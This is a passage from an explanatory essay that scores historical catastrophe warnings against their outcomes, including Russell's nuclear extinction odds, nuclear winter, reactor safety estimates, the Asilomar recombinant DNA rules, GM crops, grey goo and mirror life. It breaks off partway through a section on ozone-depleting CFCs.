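In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years if the great powers failed to agree on stopping nuclear tests and more countries joined the arms race. With enough bombs in enough hands, he thought, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, a 2018 essay by the political scientist John Mueller, quotes Snow as calling this a "certainty"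 but leaves out his condition.

Part of that condition lapsed in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. The rest held, since the superpowers kept building bombs and China exploded its first in 1964. The ordinary explosives in American hydrogen bombs went off in plane crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium, but no nuclear explosion occurred outside a test. Snow's claim "failed", though the test ban partly excuses him.

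The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave odds on human survival several times, and they changed. In February 1958 he gave the human race an even chance of surviving another 40 years, according to a news report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). When a correspondent thought he had called extinction the likelier outcome, Russell (1959) replied that he had said the chances "were even". In October 1961 he told a rally in London that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. Playboy's interviewer reminded him of this a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, in *Bertrand Russell* (1963). Russell answered that the world had indeed been lucky, and that "speaking as a mathematician" he put the odds at about three to one against survival to the end of the century.

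### Scoring a war that did not happen

Russell's odds of three to one against survival to 2000 imply a 25 per cent chance of survival. If the risk was the same in each of the 37 years from 1963, the yearly risk r satisfies (1 − r)^37 = 0.25, which makes it about 3.7 per cent. A yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would have given a survival chance of 0.995^37, or 83 per cent. Survival was only 3.3 times as likely on this lower estimate as on Russell's, so someone who found the two equally believable in 1963 should still have given Russell's a 23 per cent chance of being the right one in 2000.

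| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving from 1963 to 2000 | How far survival favours this figure over Russell's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 83% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1% | 69% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3.7% (Russell) | 25% | 1 to 1 |

Survival favours even a forecast of no danger at all over Russell's by only four to one. It also barely helps to choose between the lower figures. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of what people could eat after a catastrophe, cites two models that put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. Thirty-seven years without such a war favour a risk of 0.5 per cent a year over 1 per cent by only 1.2 to 1.

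Snow's forecast is easier to score because he was so sure. If his "certainty" meant a 95 per cent chance of an explosion within ten years, then ten years without one were about 19 times as likely under a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent as under his forecast.

### When nobody would be left to count

If humanity had died out, nobody would have been alive in 2000 to say that Russell was right. In *The Fate of the Earth*, a best-selling book about nuclear war, Schell (1982) pointed out that an experiment to find out how much destruction humanity can survive might kill the experimenters.

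If 100 planets faced Russell's risk and another 100 faced a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, there would still be people on about 25 of the first group and 83 of the second after 37 years. Survivors in both groups would see an unbroken record of survival. Some philosophers argue that this record is no evidence of how much risk they ran, because survivors are bound to see it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Others reply that most of the planets still inhabited are in the safer group, so survivors should think they probably live on one of those. Philosophers have not settled this, but survival counts against Russell by at most 3.3 to 1, which is the figure on the second view, and not at all on the first.

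The difficulty mostly disappears for wars that leave survivors. Russell's minimum estimate was that a nuclear war would kill half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe, which would have left most of the world's people alive. If the risk of such a war had been 3.7 per cent a year since 1963, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been about 9 per cent. The absence of a large nuclear war is therefore fairly good evidence that the yearly risk was lower than 3.7 per cent.

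### Near misses

Close calls provide some evidence of how likely nuclear war was, which the absence of a war cannot show by itself. In January 1961, weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

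On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Some other Soviet submariners doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

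On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. Twenty years earlier, Bertrand Russell had told Playboy that the most likely cause of war was misinterpretation, for example of a meteor on a radar screen.

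These cases support Russell's account of how a war might start and make it hard to believe that the risk was negligible, although each close call ended with a safeguard working, whether a switch or a sceptical officer. There are too few cases to calculate the risk. If a serious close call happens every 20 years, the yearly risk of war is 0.5 per cent if one in ten leads to war and 2.5 per cent if one in two does. None has so far, so the fraction is unknown. *Time to extinction of civilization* uses the 21 years between the crises of 1962 and 1983 to estimate an 11 per cent chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within 40 years, but a single interval is too little evidence for so exact a figure.

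### Was the danger always exaggerated?

Mueller argues that the dangers of nuclear weapons were exaggerated. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," he writes. He gives some good examples. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1964 presidential election. Only five had tested one by then, and nine have them today. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

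But there are other possibilities. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, people were more likely than not to reach 2000, and even at Russell's figure they had a one in four chance.

Mueller's evidence about Soviet intentions is more persuasive. The historian Vojtech Mastny studied the plans of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and found that they all assumed NATO would start the war. Mueller adds that leaders who remembered the Second World War hardly needed nuclear weapons to deter them from a third. If so, a deliberate Soviet attack was always unlikely. This answers Russell less well, because he mainly feared a war that neither side intended, and officers who expect the enemy to strike first are the most likely to believe a false alarm.

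### Ozone, smoke and extinction

Russell did not explain to Playboy how a nuclear war would kill everyone, but Schell tried to. He thought the gravest worldwide effect would be damage to the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet light. Nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Schell said extinction was possible rather than certain, but argued that since it would be an infinite loss, people should act as though it were certain. This argument applies equally to every danger with any chance of ending humanity, so it doesn't help people choose between them. Martin, in *The fate of extinction arguments*, replied that Schell had not shown a significant chance of extinction.

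Schell also expected scientists to discover further effects of nuclear war, and they soon did. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear winter*. They argued that soot from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds and block the sun, and that in many scenarios for a war of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25°C. *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, a companion paper by Paul Ehrlich and others, said that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

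The first model was crude. It had one dimension, height, and a poor account of how rain removes smoke. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, report that many later studies found milder but still serious cooling. Studies in the early 1990s had land cooling by 10 to 20°C. A later one, using 150 million tonnes of soot in a modern climate model, had the whole world cooling by 7 to 8°C on average. (The oceans cool less than the land, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

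Scientists now disagree most about smaller wars. One team calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world by up to 1.6°C. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter, because much less soot rose high enough to last. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists tend to find severe effects and weapons scientists tend to doubt them, and he is suspicious of the laboratories' interests. But researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found more cooling than Los Alamos had, though it did not last as long as the original team had calculated.

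Real fires give mixed evidence about how high smoke from burning cities would rise. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to damage harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed low and cooled only the region. But smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. Nobody knows which of these fires a burning city would resemble. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties at every step from the explosions to the harvest, and noted that many older studies assumed wars with more warheads than now exist.

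The claim that nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter is therefore "untested". Extinction looks less likely than Russell or Schell feared. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, but they think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Schell's ozone effect is also real. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia, though this is far less severe than the end of life on land.

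### Did protest and treaties lower the risk?

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* dismisses most predictions of catastrophe, but accepts that nuclear war once threatened humanity's existence and that dismantling warheads has reduced the danger. The danger counts as "averted" only if the reduction was partly due to the warnings, and the end of the Cold War is a more obvious cause.

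Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that warnings of nuclear winter changed US or Soviet policy. People mostly used the warnings to support what they already wanted. President Reagan cited them to argue for missile defence, the Pentagon to argue for deterrence, and Soviet officials to argue for their own arms control proposals. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said years later that the nuclear winter studies had been a great stimulus to him, but he was speaking from memory, and the Soviet economy also could not afford the arms race. Governments have not cut their arsenals as far as Sagan (1983) wanted, which was to a small percentage of their size at the time. He put the threshold for nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and the world still has six times the higher number.

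The 1963 test ban is a better case for the protesters. Russell and many others campaigned against testing, partly because fallout was contaminating milk, and the National Academies committee credits public concern with spurring governments to restrict tests. The treaty ended most open-air testing, so it probably prevented some cancers. Whether it made war less likely is unknown. Russell's forecast of extinction is best classed as "untested", because humanity could have survived even if its chance was only one in four, and nobody can tell whether the chance was better than that.

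### Reactor accidents, predicted and actual

Many people who feared the bomb also came to fear nuclear power. The American environmentalist Stewart Brand, quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?*, recalled that his childhood terror of nuclear weapons had carried over to power stations. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, but its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and without cooling the fuel melts and may release radioactive material.

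In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. Some fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The journalist John Fuller described the accident in *We Almost Lost Detroit* (1975). Campaigners could also cite a government study from the mid-1960s, which estimated that the worst accident would kill 45,000 people. Officials had kept the study from the public until 1973. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire.

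An official study responding to such fears came out in the same year as Fuller's book. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen listed the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each. They estimated one meltdown for every 20,000 years that a reactor runs. With 100 reactors operating, they estimated that an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more would happen about once in a million years. In their worst case, 3,300 people would die quickly and about 45,000 would die later from cancer. In January 1979 the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for the report's summary, after reviewers found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, happened two months later.

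| Accident | Quick deaths from the accident or its radiation | Later deaths | People who had to leave for months or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | None detected | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 | Estimates of 4,000 to 16,000 from cancer, some higher | About 350,000 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | None | One cancer death officially accepted, and about 2,300 linked to the evacuation and its aftermath | About 150,000 |

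The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's figure implies that there should have been about one meltdown. There have been three such accidents, involving five reactors. If his figure were right, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 8 per cent. However, his team studied two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed. American reactors have had one such accident in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, and his figure gives about a one-in-five chance of at least one in that time. He was probably too optimistic, but the American record alone is not enough to prove it.

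The campaigners correctly predicted that a serious accident would happen, but their largest death tolls were too high. Chernobyl caused about a hundredth as many early deaths as Rasmussen's worst case, and even the higher of the two cancer estimates in the table is well below his. But the 49,000 residents of Pripyat, the town next to Chernobyl, never moved back. Fuller was right that a country could lose a city to a reactor accident, though he expected this to happen mainly through the deaths of its inhabitants.

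### What it cost to heed the warning

Coal smoke kills people every year, even without an accident. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They calculated how many people would have died if fossil fuels, mostly coal, had produced the reactors' electricity instead. At the death rates they used, replacing one large reactor with coal would kill roughly 200 people a year, so replacing about twenty would kill as many people in a year as the lower estimate for Chernobyl. Modern coal plants with good filters kill fewer people than these rates imply.

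That study counts only the lives saved by reactors that ran, so it leaves out the lives lost because protesters stopped others from being built. In 2017, Peter Lang came closer to estimating those losses. His figure of up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide depends on the assumption that construction would have kept accelerating and costs would have kept falling.

In the United States, costs had started to rise before most of the protests. Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that the cost of building each kilowatt of capacity nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity also grew much more slowly than power companies had expected. The companies later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and after 1978 they ordered no more for decades. Orders had already collapsed when the Three Mile Island accident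 happened in 1979, so the accident cannot have caused the collapse.

Opponents caused some of the extra cost. In 1971 they won a court case that forced the government to review each plant's environmental effects, which delayed many licences. Later safety rules required expensive changes to half-built reactors. Yet Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising labour, only some of which came from regulation. France, where a state-owned company built a few standard designs, kept building reactors through the 1980s despite protests. American campaigners probably hastened a decline that had already begun for financial reasons, and only a small part of the deaths from coal can fairly be blamed on them.

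Germany is a clearer case, because construction costs cannot explain closing reactors that are already built. Its anti-nuclear movement grew out of protests in the 1970s, and after Fukushima the government shut eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha compared how German power stations ran after the closures with a model of how they would have run had the reactors stayed open. Coal and gas plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and the researchers estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

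## Engineered microbes and self-copying nanomachines

Radioactive material from a damaged reactor thins out as it spreads, but something that can copy itself might multiply, so that a tiny escape grows into a disaster. Two famous warnings of this kind date from the late twentieth century. One was about bacteria carrying genes from other species, which laboratories now make every day. The other was about microscopic self-copying machines, which nobody has built.

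### Scientists halt their own experiments

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a plasmid open with an enzyme and join in a piece of DNA from another species, making a molecule called recombinant DNA. They then put the loop back into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. The added piece is usually one gene or less, under a thousandth of the cell's DNA, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

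In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might give people cancer, as he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022). Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but the experiment did not go ahead.

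Other researchers soon put antibiotic-resistance genes and frog DNA into *E. coli*. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They feared that the new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants "with unpredictable effects", but they gave no date or death toll and said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

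In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution.

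| Risk level | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and probably slight | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to make the microbe more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something harmful | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
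| High | Possibly severe harm to people or nature | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste |

The weakened bacteria were the most original idea. Biologists could breed strains that needed nutrients found only in the laboratory, so that even a careless worker would be unlikely to start an outbreak. American rules later required some experiments to use strains in which only one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The scientists at Asilomar also agreed to hold off on some experiments, including any that copied genes from the most dangerous germs. They acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

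### Cambridge and the books of 1977

On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued detailed rules based on the Asilomar agreement. The same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing about a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein", as quoted in Time magazine's *Doomsday: Tinkering with Life*.

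Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 to halt experiments at the two highest levels of containment for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and it later extended the halt. It also appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH rules with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977 and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Cambridge has since become a world centre of biotechnology. In 2026 actors restaged the hearing in the same room, according to GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026).

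Michael Rogers, a journalist who had attended Asilomar, told the story of the scientists' debate in *Biohazard* (1977). *Gene Envy* (1977), a review in The Harvard Crimson, criticized him for leaving out the money involved. Stanford's biochemists had $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects, which gave them a reason to want loose rules. The grants also make their decision to stop work in 1974 more impressive, since they were risking their own funding and careers.

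*Who Should Play God?*, by Ted Howard and Jeremy Rifkin, was a broader attack. Rifkin feared accidents too, but he and Howard were at least as worried that governments and companies would use genetic engineering to redesign people. That prediction is mostly untested. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice has not become routine.

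Critics quoted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) feared an accident in which *E. coli* engineered to make insulin might start "churning out insulin in our guts". Diabetics have used insulin from engineered microbes since 1982, and there is no known case of this happening. The gut digests insulin anyway, which is why diabetics have to inject it.

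### The polyoma experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH designed the most direct test of Pollack's fear. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40. Mice catch it from very small doses and then make antibodies, so a blood test reveals even a mild infection. Rowe and Martin put the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. If bacteria could deliver a working virus, the mice should have caught it.

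It took years to get an answer from the experiment. The rules required the highest level of containment, and in May 1977 opponents sued to stop the work. A court refused to block it in March 1978, according to *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. Fredrickson later wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to measure the risks they were meant to control.

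Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the main results in 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of DNA from the polyoma virus infected none of the mice. The researchers then joined two copies end to end, which makes it easier for a mouse cell to cut out one complete virus. They put this double copy into a virus that attacks bacteria and injected that virus into mice. Some became infected, though the altered virus was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

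Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that the second result showed a new way for a virus to spread, and that the NIH was presenting the experiments as more reassuring than they were. They were right that there was some risk. But a laboratory accident would be more like the feeding test than an injection of specially arranged DNA, and adding one of the worst kinds of gene anyone had proposed had not made *E. coli* dangerous to eat.

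At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They agreed that adding recombinant DNA could not turn K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, into a germ that causes disease. Causing an epidemic takes many genes working together, and over decades in the laboratory K-12 had lost several of the abilities it would need. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules had not consulted these specialists. There was some evidence against the specialists' conclusion, because weakened strains survived in people's guts better than their designers had predicted.

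The NIH relaxed the rules in steps (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). It lowered most containment levels in December 1978, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the rules voluntary. But the next year the NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 to keep them compulsory for institutions the NIH funded.

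### Did containment prevent anything?

The warning meets the first two parts of the test for "averted". Berg and his colleagues named an action, and scientists took it because of them. It fails the third part, at least for ordinary gene splicing. If containment had been preventing an epidemic, one should have followed once the rules were relaxed and thousands of laboratories were working without it. Talbot reported in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones with no demonstrated hazard. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that three decades of the research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ.

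The absence of an epidemic is much stronger evidence than the absence of a nuclear war, because researchers have run so many experiments. If a million independent experiments each had a one-in-100,000 chance of starting an epidemic, we would expect ten epidemics, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000. The actual experiments were not all independent, since most put fairly harmless genes into the same feeble bacterium, so they provide less evidence about unusual combinations.

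The claim that ordinary gene splicing would cause an epidemic has therefore proved wrong. The fear was better founded for the experiments that the scientists at Asilomar chose not to do. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and even some that had been vaccinated. Governments have never lifted the controls on work with dangerous germs, so nobody knows how many accidents those controls have prevented. Investigators still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, the general fear of an escape was right, whether or not anyone had engineered the virus.

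It was still reasonable for Berg and his colleagues to ask for a pause when they could not estimate the danger. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the rules delayed research by two or three years at most. Much of that delay occurred because the first rules included no procedure for changing them. Researchers also did not always follow the rules. Yi describes how some in San Francisco broke them while racing to clone the insulin gene.

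### The campaign against modified crops

The next public fight over recombinant DNA was about organisms that companies meant to release. US farmers began growing genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Most were engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, to make a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that is poisonous to certain insects, or both. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the crops, and newspapers called them "Frankenstein foods".

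Campaigners warned that genetically modified food might be poisonous or cause allergies. In 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats, but reviewers for the Royal Society found his experiment too flawed to support any conclusion. The best evidence about people comes from comparing countries. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies compared North America, where people had eaten these foods for twenty years, with Britain and western Europe, where they ate very little. It found no difference in trends for cancer, obesity, kidney disease or food allergies that the crops could explain.

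Such a comparison could miss a small effect, but the claim that eating the crops would cause widespread harm has failed. The fear of allergies had some basis, because in the 1990s a seed company abandoned an experimental soybean after finding that it contained a Brazil-nut protein that people with nut allergies reacted to. Whether glyphosate causes cancer is a separate question. The International Agency for Research on Cancer put it in the same "probably carcinogenic" category as DDT in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer.

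The ecological warnings were more accurate. Campaigners and many scientists predicted that weeds and insects would become resistant, as Carson had seen insects do with DDT. More than 50 species of weed now survive glyphosate, though some evolved this resistance where nobody grew modified crops. Several major pests have become resistant to Bt crops. Experience with the pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton, suggests that this was partly preventable. American regulators required farmers to plant some ordinary cotton as a refuge, so that susceptible moths would survive and breed with resistant ones. The moth stayed susceptible in Arizona for years, until a programme that combined Bt cotton with releases of sterile moths wiped it out there. In India few farmers planted refuges, and the moth became resistant.

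British researchers tested how genetically modified crops affected wildlife by splitting more than 200 fields between modified and ordinary crops. In 2003 they reported fewer weeds, bees and butterflies in the modified beet and oilseed rape, because farmers could kill weeds more thoroughly. The modified maize had more weeds and more of some kinds of insect. The claim that the crops would reduce wildlife in fields was partly right, although Bt crops also let many farmers spray less insecticide.

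The crops' engineered genes escaped too. In 2010 researchers found them in most of the oilseed rape growing wild along roads in North Dakota. The genes have done little damage there, since surviving a weedkiller is no advantage where nobody sprays it. The prediction that modified plants would overrun the countryside has not come true so far.

The economic warning that a few companies would control farmers' seed and charge more for it was largely correct. The US Department of Agriculture found that seed prices for crops grown mostly from genetically modified seed rose by 463 per cent between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers received for their crops rose by 56 per cent. Farmers still bought the seed because it was profitable. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that adopting modified crops had raised farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average, so the stronger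 warning that the crops would ruin farmers has not come true. After an outcry in 1999, the seed company Monsanto promised not to sell seeds engineered to grow into sterile plants. This averted one form of dependence, but Monsanto's contracts already forbade farmers to save seed.

Acting on the health warning could be dangerous. In 2002, when nearly three million Zambians needed food aid, their government refused American maize because some of it was genetically modified. Other food arrived later, and nobody has established how many people died because of the delay.

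### Drexler's grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler described a more extreme kind of escape in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed machines the size of large molecules, called assemblers, that would build things by controlling exactly where chemical reactions occurred. With the right instructions, an assembler could build another assembler.

Drexler imagined a nanomachine that took 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours, the population would have doubled 36 times, turning one machine into about 69 billion (2³⁶). In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, although he noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that. He worried that a tough machine able to feed on almost anything might escape and consume living things faster than they could grow back. He called this the grey goo problem and concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents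 with replicating assemblers". He also thought that people might deliberately misuse the technology.

The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because he thought each could produce things that copy themselves. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation, but he feared that a small group with enough knowledge could cause a disaster with these technologies. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

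Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers would be too fat to fit in the space. They would also be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off. Drexler answered in a published exchange in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and the ribosomes that make proteins in cells already build complicated molecules without them. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips.

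Each of them was partly right. Bacteria are molecular machinery that copies itself, so the broadest claim that such machinery is impossible is wrong. But grey goo would have to outcompete life, and the existence of bacteria doesn't show that anyone could build a harder, faster version that works without water. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that waste heat would also limit how fast grey goo could spread. If the machines spread slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume all living matter, which might give people time to respond.

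Drexler changed his view of the accident. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that a molecular factory would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. It could use small devices that were fixed in place, fed with special chemicals and unable to work outside the factory. They argued that somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately, and they thought weapons were a more serious danger. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

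Drexler's warning about what assemblers might do is untested because nobody has made one. Chemists have built molecular motors, and DNA structures that copy themselves when researchers supply ready-made parts, but nothing that can gather its own materials and spread. The absence of grey goo so far is therefore not evidence for or against his warning. However, Drexler's 2004 paper is a good reason to think an accident is less likely than he first suggested.

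### Mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark fifty years since the original conference. They discussed subjects that the 1975 meeting had largely left out, such as biological weapons, and a new danger known as mirror life. Two months earlier, 38 scientists had published an article in *Science* warning against creating mirror life.

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune cells recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules and cut up the germs' proteins with enzymes that also depend on shape, so both steps might fail against a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror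 Life* (2025) describes the fear that such a bacterium would spread lethal infections through a large share of animal and plant species.

The bacterium might also starve, because many of the sugars and amino acids around it would have the wrong handedness. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the scientists' reply that the lack of predators might make up for scarce food, and that somebody could engineer the bacterium to eat ordinary nutrients.

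Nobody can build a mirror organism yet, and some scientists think it is more than ten years away. But chemists have already made mirror enzymes, and in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Like grey goo, mirror life is untested, but it is less speculative because ordinary bacteria show that the basic design works.

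The scientists behind the warning also avoided one mistake of the 1970s by including experts on immunity and ecology from the start. Some had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. A ban should sacrifice fewer benefits than the pause of 1974 did, since chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell. But the ban may be harder to maintain, because every country with the necessary skills has to agree. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends that the United States start with China.

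Rowe and Martin could test the fear about recombinant DNA in mice, using a virus that does not make people ill. An equivalent test of a mirror bacterium would require creating one, which the scientists want nobody to do. Researchers can still expose immune cells to mirror proteins and check whether ordinary bacteria can live on food that has no handedness. The warning would be much weaker if mirror proteins provoked a strong immune response or if ordinary bacteria barely grew on that food.

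## The ozone layer and global warming

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that by their calculations the gas in spray cans would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that carbon dioxide and similar gases were already warming the planet. Both warnings were good science. Governments have since banned almost all production of the spray-can gases for ordinary uses, but carbon dioxide emissions are still growing.

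### How the gas in a spray can reaches the ozone layer

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they hardly react with anything. They do not burn or poison people, and they barely dissolve in water. Molina and Rowland realised that nothing in the lower atmosphere would break them down either. The gases would drift upwards for decades until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light split off their chlorine atoms. Two reactions would follow:

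Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

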